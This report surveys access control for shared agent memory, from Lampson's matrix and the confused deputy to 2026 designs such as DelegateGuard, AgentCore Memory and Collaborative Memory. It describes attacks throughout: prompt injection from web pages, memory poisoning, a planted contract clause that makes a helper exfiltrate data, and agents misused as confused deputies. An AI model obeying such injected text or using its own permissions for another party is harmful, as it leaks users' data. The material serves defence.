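# Access control lists for agent memory

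## Agent memory and the access matrix

An access control list is attached to something stored in a computer and records who may do what to it. If Alice may edit a file, Bob may read it and nobody else may open it, the file's list has two entries. Operating systems and databases have used such lists, or similar mechanisms, since the time-sharing machines of the 1960s. Software built on language models now needs them too, because it has begun to store memories that several people and programs read and write.

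An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search, ordinary software called the harness carries it out, and the model gets the result and chooses again. The context is the text that the harness gives the model at one step, and it is the model's only information apart from what its weights retain from training. A memory store is a collection of records that outlasts the step, and usually the session, and the harness can put those records back into a later context.

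Memory can greatly improve an agent's performance. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes a hypothetical debugging assistant without memory that on Monday retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. The same survey reports results from MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks that run over several sessions. An agent with active memory completed over 80% of the tasks, compared with roughly 45% for a model with only a long context.

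In this report's running example, a company has a project assistant that serves Alice, her colleague Bob and an outside contractor, Carol. Four components read or write the assistant's memory: a planner that chooses actions, a web reader that fetches pages, a summariser that condenses old records and a human administrator. The memory has five stores: standing instructions, Alice's private notes, team notes, saved web results and an audit log.

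### One turn of the cycle

Suppose Bob asks when the new supplier will make its first delivery. The harness searches the stores for a handful of records that resemble the question, such as a team note on the contract and a page that the web reader saved last week. It then assembles the context, with the standing instructions at the top, the records below them and Bob's question at the end. The planner reads this context and chooses an action, such as answering or sending the web reader back to the supplier's site. Finally, a new record, such as "First delivery due 14 May", goes into memory under team notes, where it will help the next person who asks, or mislead them if the date is wrong.

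Du writes the cycle as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$ (Bob's question), $M_t$ is the whole memory at that step, $R$ is the operation that reads from it, and $g_t$ is the current goals. The model, $\pi_\theta$, turns all this into an action $a_t$. In the second equation, $U$ produces the memory for the next step from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the outside world and any reward signal $r_t$. According to Du, in a well-designed system $U$ not only appends but also summarises, removes duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes.

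Neither $R$ nor $U$ takes the requester's identity as an argument. $R(M_t, x_t)$ depends only on the memory and the input, so the same question retrieves the same records whether Bob or Carol asks it, unless $x_t$ happens to include a name, which is then treated as ordinary text. Much of access control for agent memory consists of adding the identity argument and ensuring that nobody can falsify it.

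Who decides to write to memory also matters. Some systems follow fixed rules, such as storing a summary after a set number of turns. Others offer the memory operations to the model as tools, so a record's author may not be a person. *MemLineage* (2026), a defence for agent memory, assumes that the host process writes some entries at a user's request and that the agent writes others when it selects its own observations to keep.

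### Kinds of store

The model can combine, repeat and act on anything that enters its context, which is not a store even though people often call it short-term memory. A permission on Alice's notes can keep them out of the context, but it can't restrict what the model does with them once they are in.

Among the things that persist, a private store, such as Alice's notes, belongs to one principal, the security term for a person, agent or service that holds permissions and is accountable for what happens under its name. A shared store, such as the team notes, has several readers and often several writers. An instruction file is special because the harness loads it into every context without a search, and the planner treats its contents as orders. A log records who did what. It is useful only if nobody can alter the old entries, and the model seldom needs to see it.

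*Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the tradeoff between shared and private storage in hardware terms. Agents with a common pool can reuse each other's knowledge, but they also overwrite each other's data and read stale facts. Separate stores prevent this, but the agents' versions of the facts diverge. The paper places most real systems somewhere between the two. Du is more critical of the multi-agent frameworks of early 2026, finding that they either share everything, which leaks private information, or share nothing, which stops knowledge from passing between agents.

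A memory's subject does not always determine where it belongs. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes user-centred memory, which holds facts about the person served and their preferences, from agent-centred memory, which holds what the agent has learned about doing its work. "Bob wants figures in euros" is clearly about a user. But "Ask this supplier for the bulk rate; Alice got it in March" is both a useful lesson for the agent and a fact about Alice's dealings, and it would be useful to Carol, who may be bidding against the supplier.

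### Lampson's access matrix

Every dispute over such a record involves a requester (or subject), who is asking for access; an object, which they want to access; and an operation, which they want to perform on it. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, arranged these in a table. He was concerned with a machine with many users, where one person's malice or error could destroy another's data, expose it, or use up the machine's resources. He added that these concerns are just as strong if "program" replaces "user", which is why the scheme suits agents such as the web reader, a program that can do as much damage as a person.

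In the access matrix each row belongs to a requester (Lampson's word is "domain") and each column to an object. The cell where they meet lists the operations that this requester may perform on this object. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* states it as a function. For a subject $s$ and an object $o$,

$$ops(s, o) \subseteq OP$$

where $OP$ is the set of all operations in the system and $ops(s,o)$ is whichever of them the cell permits. An empty cell is the empty set. In Lampson's own small example, domain 1 has "owner", "read" and "write" on file 1, and has given "read" to domains 2 and 3. "Owner" is a permission of another order, since whoever holds it can add entries elsewhere in the column. So the matrix also governs who may change the matrix.

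Real access matrices are mostly blank, so storing one whole would waste space. A designer can instead store each column with its object as an access control list (ACL), which records who may do what to a given store. Or the designer can give each row to its requester as a capability list. Each entry in that list is a capability, an unforgeable token that names an object and permits an operation on it.

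An ACL stores a column of the access matrix, and a capability list stores a row. The ACL on Alice's notes shows at once who can reach them, but finding out what the web reader can do means checking every store. Capability lists make it easy to see what the web reader can do, but hard to see who can reach the notes. A guard can accept a valid capability without asking who holds it, which is quick, but to revoke access, Alice may have to track down every copy. A guard using an ACL needs the requester's true name. Lampson's solution was for the system, never the sender, to supply the name. If process 6389 sends 31, 45 and 9, the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45 and 9, and the sender cannot alter the first number. A line in a prompt that reads "this request comes from Alice" has no such protection against forgery.

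### The project assistant's table

For the project assistant the matrix has four rows and five columns. Only three cells have anything in them yet, and those are proposals.

| | Standing instructions | Alice's private notes | Team notes | Saved web results | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | | | | | write? |
| Web reader | write? | | | | |
| Summariser | | read? | | | |
| Human administrator | | | | | |

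The web reader should not have permission to write standing instructions, because it handles pages that strangers wrote. With that permission, a stranger's sentence could end up at the top of every later context for Alice, Bob and Carol, with the same authority as company policy. Denying this permission does little harm, because whatever the web reader finds belongs in the saved web results.

The summariser's access to Alice's notes is a harder case. It has to read her notes to condense them, and Alice may well want that. But if the same component also writes the team notes, her remark about a colleague's illness can appear in Friday's team summary, even though nobody gave Bob or Carol permission to read her notes. Each permission looks reasonable by itself, but having both in the summariser's row of the matrix makes the leak possible.

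The audit log has to record the planner's actions, but write access normally allows changing and deleting entries as well as adding them. A planner misled by a hostile web page could then remove the evidence. This cell needs a narrower operation, append, which adds entries but cannot change or delete existing ones.

Twenty cells with two operations each make 40 possible grants, so there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to fill in the table. If write splits into append, change and delete, the 40 grants become 80. The rows are still too coarse, because the planner works for Alice at ten o'clock and for Carol at eleven. Unless the system distinguishes between the two cases, Carol may use the planner to reach memory she could not open herself, which is one form of the confused deputy problem. A row for each pairing of the three automated components with the three people, plus one for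 the administrator, makes 10 rows, 50 cells and 100 grants with read and write alone.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

A designer can't compare a trillion tables, so they need rules for filling in one. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, offers eight design principles for protection, presented more as warnings than as laws. The best known is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to investigate afterwards, since only a program that held a privilege can have misused it.

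A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, covers the blank cells. Access decisions should be based on permission rather than exclusion, so a blank cell means no access. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people soon notice a mistake that refuses access, because it stops someone from working, while a mistake that allows access may go unnoticed for years. Under this principle, the table above describes an assistant that can do nothing, not even read its own instructions. Every entry therefore needs an argument in its favour, and the table can't be completed until those arguments have been made.

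The access matrix protects memory only if requests cannot bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They draw two consequences that apply to agents almost unchanged. The system must have a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and it should be wary of remembering the result of an earlier check. If the harness establishes on Monday that Carol may read the team notes and keeps reusing that answer, she will still be able to read them after her contract ends on Wednesday. Agent memory can also be reached in more ways than a file system's users might expect: lookup by record number, search by similarity of meaning, the summariser's nightly run, and backups. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a design for agents on mobile phones, calls for the same authorization checks on semantic search as on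 direct access.

Some software has to do the checking. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, named this idea the reference monitor. It stands between requesters and objects and compares every attempted access with the list of authorized ones. The report says that any real mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. It then assesses GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, against these requirements. Most of that system ran with the memory checks suspended, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too big to verify.

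A language model would make a worse monitor than GCOS III did. Its billions of parameters rule out complete analysis, and text in its context can change its behaviour, so it is almost open to tampering by design. The monitor belongs in the harness, where a small amount of ordinary code can look up the relevant cell of the access matrix and refuse any access the cell doesn't permit.

### Why a memory is not an ordinary file

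The five stores differ from folders on a disk first in that their records are harder to divide by who may read them. A payroll database has a salary column, which an administrator can close to everyone outside the payroll office. Agent memory consists largely of sentences. "Alice thinks Bob's budget is too low, and Carol's rate goes up in June" has one author, but three people have an interest in who reads it, and no single list of readers suits both halves. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for memory shared among agents, notes that the relevance score a search computes from a record's text cannot indicate who may read the record, what source it derives from, or whether somebody has since revoked that source. Its records therefore include an owner, a visibility setting, references to their sources and an optional trust label alongside the text.

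A language model also differs from ordinary software in how it handles the text it reads. A text editor that opens a file containing the words "delete all invoices" displays them, but a language model with the same words in its context may start deleting invoices. In prompt injection, the model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Memory poisoning is getting false or hostile content stored so that it affects the agent later. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A false delivery date poisons the team notes without instructing anyone to do anything, and an injected command can do harm immediately without leaving anything in memory.

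Conventional systems have a partial defence here, since they treat permission to read a file and permission to execute it as separate entries in the matrix. Sentences in an agent's memory have no separate execute permission. *AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, tries to add one by marking retrieved memories as non-executable data. This seems worth doing, but the model still reads the marked text, and unless code outside the model also limits what it can do next, the protection depends largely on the model respecting the mark.

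A poisoned record can cause harm long after it is stored. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a manipulated web page during routine browsing and saves a summary to long-term storage. Days or weeks later, in another session and perhaps on another task, the summary steers the agent's choice of tools. A filter that inspects one conversation at a time cannot connect that choice to the original page. In the project assistant, the web reader might fetch the page for Bob in March and Alice might act on it in April. A milder version of this problem can occur without an attacker. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had.

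### From an unexplored idea to a crowded one

Du's March 2026 survey called database-style access control lists for natural-language records "a natural but unexplored solution". This was a fair description of the general state of things. In the same month, *AC4A* (2026), a permission system for agents that call online services and browse the web, described such agents as operating with "no comparable mechanism" to file permissions. Yu and colleagues were still listing as open questions whether one agent may read another's long-term memory, and whether the unit of access should be a document, a chunk or a single record. "Unexplored" was a little strong, though, because Collaborative Memory, a 2025 design by Rezazadeh and colleagues, already had private and shared stores and represented permissions as a graph linking users to agents, according to *AIM* (2026), a later memory framework.

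Within months, several systems had offered answers, and by June the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) treated shared writing under access control as a first-class design concern. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), from July, uses roles similar to those in shared office documents. Owners control a workspace and its memory, stewards can edit, and viewers can load and query but not change the original.

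The closest match to Du's suggestion came in August. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) attaches an access control list to each document and allows user $u$, working through agent $g$, to read document $d$ on occasion $c$ only if

$$\kappa(d) \le C_p \ \land\ u \in \mathrm{ACL}(d) \ \land\ \mathrm{scope}(d) \cap \Theta_p(g) \ne \emptyset \ \land\ \mathrm{purpose}(c) \in \mathrm{Purpose}_p$$

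The subscript $p$ stands for the policy profile in force. A document must pass four tests, one of which is the ACL check carried over from files. Its classification $\kappa(d)$ must not exceed the profile's ceiling $C_p$, the user must be on its ACL, its business scope must overlap with the scope $\Theta_p(g)$ open to this agent, and the purpose must be one that the profile permits. If Bob asks about the supplier, being on the ACL for a team note is not enough, because the agent working for him must also qualify. An action is admissible only if every document in its context passes all four tests.

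Checking permissions at retrieval does not guarantee that the answer will keep protected information private. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for memory shared by several principals, includes cases where a system took the correct restrictive action but then confirmed the type of the protected medical chart in its reply. Enforcing permissions also does not determine which ones to grant. *AC4A* states that it enforces whatever permissions it is given and does not prescribe them.

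The new designs also differ in how large an object is. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory* grants access to a whole workspace. *AgentKernel* labels each memory separately, on the grounds that a single label for an entire session would have to treat everything in it as being as secret as the most secret item and as unreliable as the least reliable one, which would make most of the memory unusable. By that reasoning, the five columns of the project assistant's table are a simplification, and each line of the team notes might need its own access control list.

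## Whose permission counts when an agent acts for someone

Each entry on an access control list begins with a name. When Alice opens her notes in a text editor, the operating system looks up Alice, because the editor runs under her account. When Carol types a question and the planner searches memory in response, the harness could look up at least four names: Carol, who asked; the project assistant, which the company's servers treat as one service with one account; the planner, the component that composed the search; or only this run of the planner, which began when Carol pressed Enter and will end when she has her answer.

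The list could name Carol, since her contract determines what she should see and she can answer for any misuse. It could name the assistant's account, which is the easiest to check because it opens the connection to the database. If it names components, an administrator can give the summariser access to records that should be kept from the web reader. Naming each run would allow the narrowest access. For example, a run that Alice started to find a delivery date doesn't need her private notes, although both she and the planner may read them. But the assistant may start thousands of runs a day, too many for anyone to list by hand.

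*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) divides the parties whose permission might count into five layers: the human user, the organisation that operates the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the databases and services that carry out requests. Authority starts with the human and should shrink at each step down. The operator's permission also matters, because it may forbid something the user wants or give the agent tools the user has no right to use. The review also separates authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the call is allowed. For example, a valid token can show which agent is calling without establishing what its user may see.

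### Three rules for Carol's request

Suppose Carol is about to bid on installation work and asks the planner what Alice expects to pay for it. The answer is in Alice's private notes. Carol is not allowed to read those notes, but the planner is, because Alice often asks it to look things up in them.

If the harness checks the agent's rights, the search succeeds and Carol learns the budget. The planner has become a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party leads into using its own permissions on that party's behalf. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the condition in terms of a set $\mathbf{R}$ of permitted pairs of requester and object:

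$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin \mathbf{R} \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in \mathbf{R}$$

In its example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for administrative work and answers the question.

Developers who add no checks may end up with this rule. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited specific versions of three public toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payments. All three let a developer limit which tools the agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, a scripted model output contained a call to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it as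 it would any other call. A small gate that compared the account with the operator's list of verified accounts refused the same call. Similarly, giving the planner a "read memory" tool that accepts any store's name does not settle whether it may read Alice's notes for Carol.

If the harness checks the user's rights instead, it finds no entry for Carol and refuses. But when Alice asks the web reader to check the supplier's site, this rule lets it do everything she can do until it finishes, including reading her private notes. A hostile sentence on the site may lead it to read them. The harness also has no user to check when the summariser starts its nightly run on a schedule.

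The harness can also require both. In the notation of the access matrix, the operations open to user $u$ working through component $c$ on object $o$ are then

$$ops(u, c, o) = ops(u, o) \cap ops(c, o)$$

Carol's request fails because she has no permission on the notes, and the web reader's fails because the web reader has none. This rule is the best default of the three, but it is sometimes too permissive and sometimes too strict. If a poisoned team note contains an instruction to copy Alice's private notes into the team notes, the rule lets her planner do it because both Alice and the planner have permission. Only limiting permissions to what the task needs (least privilege) would stop this. The rule is too strict with the audit log, where the planner has to append an entry for everything it does for Carol, who has no permission on the log. Applied literally, the rule would either leave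 Carol's actions out of the log or force the administrator to give her access to it.

The obvious fix is to let the planner append to the log with its own permissions and do everything else with the user's. The planner must then use the correct permissions for each action. A commercial computing company that had the same arrangement in the 1970s lost its billing records.

### The compiler and the billing file

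*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes events from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true, with inessential details changed. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and a customer could name a file where it would write optional debugging output.

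Tymshare also wanted to know which features of the language people used, so its programmers had the compiler record statistics in a file called (SYSX)STAT. Customers were not supposed to write to that file, so the programmers gave the compiler itself a "home files license", which allowed it to write any file in its own directory, including the billing records in (SYSX)BILL.

A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed the request because the compiler had a license to write to that file, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

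Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write anything in SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the code was written, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output there. It could refuse to write to (SYSX)BILL by name, but other files in the directory were sensitive too, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the compiler received its license. To notice that it had become wrong, a programmer would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

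Tymshare's repair was a new system call to "switch hats", which let the compiler declare which authority it was using before it opened a file. A request to open the billing file "by the authority vested in me by my invoker" would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority didn't involve files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to include fourteen boolean operators.

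With capabilities, the compiler would not have to keep track of whose authority it was using. It would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. The compiler would write each kind of data through the matching capability and would never need to handle a file name.

The planner has the same problem as the compiler whenever it holds its own permission and accepts a record's name from someone else. The planner's problem is arguably worse, because the compiler had separate lines of code for statistics and debugging output, while the planner's reasons for a search are spread across everything in its context.

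### Why a list of names invites the mistake

Access control lists and capability lists can record the same access matrix, but the two systems differ in how requests are made and how permissions are transferred. The matrix doesn't show these differences because it only records permissions at a single moment. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls the belief that the two systems are equivalent the "equivalence myth".

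1. Under access control lists, a program asks for an object by name, and the name carries no permission. Anyone can type "(SYSX)BILL".
2. The guard looks up the program that makes the request and counts every permission the program holds. The program doesn't select one. Miller and colleagues call this ambient authority.
3. A deputy holds permissions from more than one source, usually its own and its client's.
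4. When the client supplies a name and the deputy passes it on, the deputy's own permission can therefore satisfy a request that the client had no right to make.
5. A capability joins the name to the permission. To tell the deputy which object to use, the client must hand over a capability for it, and a client without access has none to hand over.

It follows that under capabilities Carol cannot even phrase the attack. She can type the words "Alice's private notes", but typed words open nothing.

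The second premise is the one to challenge, because a harness can attach the user's identity to every request, so that the guard no longer checks the planner's permissions alone. This is the hat-switching call again, and it works well enough for one user and one agent. It becomes awkward when a single run draws on several authorities, such as when the planner merges a task from Alice with one from Bob and also keeps its own log.

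Miller and colleagues also argue that the names on an access control list are in practice stable ones, such as user accounts, because someone has to know the names and maintain the list. Capability systems give each running instance of a program its own permissions, and a new instance can receive a subset of its parent's without anyone editing a list. That would make it practical to treat each of the project assistant's task runs as a principal.

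They also answer the complaint that capabilities are hard to take back. Alice does not have to give Bob her own capability for a record. She can create a forwarder that passes his requests on, give him access to that, and keep the ability to turn it off. If Bob shares his access with a colleague, the colleague also goes through the forwarder, so both lose access to the record when Alice turns it off. However, she has to set this up in advance.

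### Where capabilities fall short

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk confirm part of this case and limit the rest. They prove that, in a small formal language, access control allows strictly more programs to run than capabilities do. They then define freedom from confused deputy attacks to mean that, for every location an attacker wants to change, either the attacker's behaviour makes no difference to the final value or the attacker could have written that value there directly.

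By this definition, capabilities stop the attack on the compiler, where the attacker designates the file, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the right capability and the attacker influences what it writes. One of the proof's examples is a trusted program that copies a value from a place the attacker controls into a place the attacker can't reach, as happens when a web server passes hostile input to a database. Similarly, if Carol may not write to the team notes, she can still ask the planner to record there that hers is the lowest quote. She has named nothing forbidden, and the planner is allowed to write to that store, so her claim ends up in the notes.

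Rajani and colleagues instead propose tracking provenance. The system labels each value with the least trusted principal whose data affected it and refuses to write that value anywhere more trusted. Their full version prevents every confused deputy attack in the little language but requires more work at run time. A language model makes such labels very coarse, because anything in the context may affect anything in the output.

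The other objection is that a model can leak a token placed in its context. In Hardy's case, the operating system kept the bits of a capability, and the compiler could only refer to them. A token in a model's context is a string of characters, which the model can repeat in an answer, save in the team notes, or include in a request to a web page that contains an instruction to send it. Many credentials are bearer secrets, which anyone who has them can use, and Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving such a key can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists the theft and replay of such credentials among its threats to multi-agent systems. The harness must therefore keep the real tokens, though it can show the model a label such as "notes-1", which is useless outside the run.

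Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, built a monitor along these lines. It keeps a table of capabilities outside the model, and each one points to a grant:

$$G = \langle h, p, L, O, S, d, r \rangle$$

Each grant contains the holder $h$, the purpose $p$, the labels $L$ of the data the holder may carry, the permitted operations $O$, the permitted destinations or "sinks" $S$, the number of further delegations $d$, and a revocation mark $r$. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor checks that the actor is the holder and that the purpose, operation, data and destination all fall within the grant. It also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant it descends from. An agent may pass on a narrower grant but can't add anything to it.

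In one example, an agent summarises a confidential contract and passes the formatting to a helper. A clause planted in the contract tells the helper to send the restrictive covenants to an outside address. The helper's grant lets it send data only in the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks the transmission and lets the summary through. In 45 similar attacks, two open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 cases, and the monitor stopped all of them. In a separate test of 90 multi-turn runs, leakage fell from 0.844 to 0.20 while the agents still completed their tasks.

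Leakage did not reach zero. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that a monitor that ignores the content and quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders, no matter how the grants are refined. If the planner is allowed to post to a page that Carol reads, a correct grant doesn't restrict what it posts there.

DelegateGuard is also a mixture, since it checks the holder's identity as well as the capability, so a stolen identifier is useless to anyone else. Hardy was wary of mixtures because he had seen systems that added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, and the combined disadvantages outweighed the gains. Still, some mixture seems hard to avoid for agent memory. Lists suit people because their names are stable and their entitlements long-lived, but runs are brief and numerous, so capabilities suit them better. The harness can look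 Carol up on the list when her run begins and issue the run's capabilities based on her entitlements.

That arrangement can still fail in two ways. A harness that tries each capability it holds until one works brings back ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues compare to trying every key on the ring. A capability can also outlast the entitlement behind it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", helpers that keep running after their supervisor has stopped, and concludes that a change of permissions during a task must interrupt the agents at work.

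### Roles, attributes and relationships

A list of individual names becomes tedious to maintain long before it becomes unsafe, so most organisations base their rules on something more general than a person. Three styles of rule are common.

Role-based access control grants permissions to roles and assigns roles to people. A rule for the project assistant might let project members read the team notes and append to them. Alice and Bob have the member role, and Carol has the contractor role. When a new colleague joins, the administrator assigns one role and doesn't have to edit each store's list. The owners, stewards and viewers in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* are roles of this kind.

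Attribute-based access control evaluates facts about the requester, the object, the operation and the circumstances. For example, a rule might let a person read a saved web result if it belongs to a project they are assigned to and their contract has not ended. Carol qualifies until her contract ends on Wednesday, and nobody has to remove her manually. The rule depends on accurate facts, so someone must keep the contract dates correct.

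Relationship-based access control grants access based on links such as ownership and membership. For example, the rule "The owner of a private note may read it, and so may whoever is covering for the owner" lets Bob read Alice's notes while he covers for her during her holiday, without giving him a new role. The system has to record that Bob is covering for Alice and delete that record when she returns.

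Each of these rules could apply to the user, the agent or both, so none of the styles determines whose permission counts. Surapani and colleagues cite Tallam's argument that how authority passes through a workflow can't be reduced to checks of these kinds at each service.

In *A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the more radical argument that any yes-or-no access rule is too rigid. In their example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both ask an agent to summarise a quarterly financial report. The manager gets the figures and the client information, while the analyst gets an overview with the client names masked. An ordinary system would have refused the analyst. A separate reasoning engine would decide how much to disclose based on the person's role, the setting, their apparent purpose, and legal and cultural norms.

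A partial answer is often more useful than a refusal. Li and colleagues also keep the decision away from the agent's main model, because prompt injection can manipulate that model. But their position paper has no experiment, and an engine that judges purpose must consider what the requester says, so Carol could try to persuade it. If a company knows the right level of detail in advance, it can store the overview and the full report as two records with different access lists instead of using an engine.

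### Amazon's AgentCore Memory

A 2025 whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions that agents raise. OAuth, the common standard for letting one program act for a person at another service, addresses part of the problem. But its permissions are broad, such as "files.read", and Surapani and colleagues observe that they don't record the purpose of the task, the relevant documents or the permitted recipients.

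Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a managed memory store for agents called AgentCore Memory. AWS's general permission system, IAM, can restrict a caller to certain operations, stores and sessions. But AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* explains that these rules match the cloud identity of whatever calls the store. Alice, Bob and Carol sign in to the assistant through an identity provider and have no cloud identities of their own. The assistant's back end calls the store for all three under the same cloud identity, so IAM rules can't limit each person to reading their own records.

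AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026), an announcement from August, describes the remedy. The company puts a gateway in front of the memory, and the back end sends the user's sign-in token with each request. The token is a signed set of statements called claims, one of which, "sub", identifies its subject. The gateway then evaluates policies written in Cedar, an open-source policy language, that can compare the request with the claims. The main pattern for keeping users apart is one line:

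`context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")`

The gateway compares "actorId", which identifies the person whose memory the request concerns, with "sub", which identifies the person named in the token. If Carol gets the planner to request Alice's records, "actorId" holds Alice's identifier and "sub" holds Carol's, so the gateway refuses. The model may supply the value of "actorId", but it can't alter "sub". The gateway refuses any request that no policy permits, and an explicit prohibition overrides a permission.

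In its simplest form, this is the user's-rights rule. A policy can also require a particular "client_id", the claim that identifies the application, which comes close to requiring both the user's and the agent's permission. A separate policy on the store can allow access only through the gateway. Without it, a back end with its own cloud permissions might bypass the gateway and reach the memory. The scheme also depends on ordinary code attaching the right token. AWS allows a back end to send the agent's own token in place of the user's, and the check would then use the agent's identity.

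The gateway exposes twelve memory operations to these policies. It excludes the three batch operations, which create, update or delete many records in one request, because the policy engine can't check each record separately. IAM can only allow or forbid a batch operation as a whole. Forbidding all three would be sensible for the project assistant, since one batch update could alter Alice's, Bob's and Carol's records together.

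Many existing systems file memories under an internal user number that doesn't match the "sub" claim. Their owners must add a claim that matches the number, separate users by namespace (a path under which the store groups records), or change how they file new records. A policy that refers to a field missing from a request may also pass validation and then block live requests. AWS therefore offers a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

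### Collaborative Memory

Keeping each person's records apart is the easy part. The company also wants Bob to benefit from what the assistant learned while working for Alice, where that is allowed. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li et al., May 2025) gives a rule for deciding when sharing is allowed.

They describe permissions with two graphs, both of which may change over time. One links users to the agents they may call. The other links agents to the resources they may use, such as databases and tools. For user $u$ at time $t$, $\mathcal{A}(u,t)$ is the set of agents open to that user, and for agent $a$, $\mathcal{R}(a,t)$ is the set of resources open to that agent. Every memory fragment $m$ carries a permanent record of when it was made and for whom, which agents contributed to it, $\mathcal{A}(m)$, and which resources they used, $\mathcal{R}(m)$. When agent $a$ serves user $u$, the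 eligible fragments are

$$\mathcal{M}(u,a,t) = \{\, m \in \mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{A}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{A}(u,t) \ \land\ \mathcal{R}(m) \subseteq \mathcal{R}(a,t) \,\}$$

An agent may use a memory fragment to serve a user only if the user has permission to use every agent that contributed to the fragment, and the serving agent has permission to access every resource the fragment came from.

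Suppose Bob may call the planner and the web reader, and the planner may use the supplier's site and the contracts folder. The shared memory holds three fragments, and the planner is serving Bob. Each of the last two columns shows a separate revocation applied to the original permissions.

| Fragment | Contributing agents | Source resources | Before | Bob loses the web reader | Planner loses the contracts folder |
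|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "First delivery due 14 May" | Web reader | Supplier's site | Eligible | Not eligible | Eligible |
| "Penalty applies if delivery slips past 14 May" | Planner, web reader | Supplier's site, contracts folder | Eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| "Bulk rate runs until June" | Planner | Contracts folder | Eligible | Eligible | Not eligible |

The harness checks both conditions against the current graphs, so a revocation applies from the next search without anyone having to find and edit the old fragments. The rule can also block more than an administrator expects. When Bob loses access to the web reader, he also loses access to the delivery date, even though it came from a public site.

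A more serious gap is that the rule has no direct link between users and resources. Its two-part condition resembles the rule that requires both permissions, but it never checks the user's own right to the source. Suppose Alice's private notes count as a resource that the planner may use, and a fragment drawn from them ends up in shared memory. Carol may call the planner, which was the only contributing agent, and the planner may read the notes, which were the only source, so the fragment is eligible for Carol. Collaborative Memory does have a private tier, searched separately for each user, but that helps only if the system filed the fragment there. To be safe, the company would have to reserve Alice's notes for an agent that Carol can't call, such as a planner of Alice's own.

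Rezazadeh and colleagues ran three experiments, with GPT-4o in every role that needed a language model. The first used 609 news articles in six subject areas and 2,556 questions that each require several pieces of information. Six specialist agents covered one subject each, and five simulated users could call all of them. The experimenters varied how many questions the users had in common. With shared memory, accuracy averaged above 0.90, slightly better than with separate memories. Calls to the knowledge bases fell by up to 61% when half the questions overlapped and 59% when three quarters did. These are the strongest results in the paper, but they are evidence only for the value of sharing, because every user had full access and there were no requests for the permission rule to block.

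In the second experiment, permissions differed by role. It used 200 invented business queries and four roles, from a market researcher to a strategy director, and only the director could call every agent. Partial sharing still reduced the number of resource calls. The queries had no correct answers to compare against, so the experiment does not show whether the restrictions made the answers worse.

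In the third experiment, five users asked five agents 100 science questions while the experimenters first added permissions, up to all 25 possible links between users and resources, and then withdrew them. Accuracy rose and fell with access. According to the usage counts, users reached only the agents and resources that the graph allowed at the time. This is good evidence that the system routed its calls correctly, but weaker evidence about secrecy, because a count of calls can't show whether a shared fragment contained information it shouldn't have.

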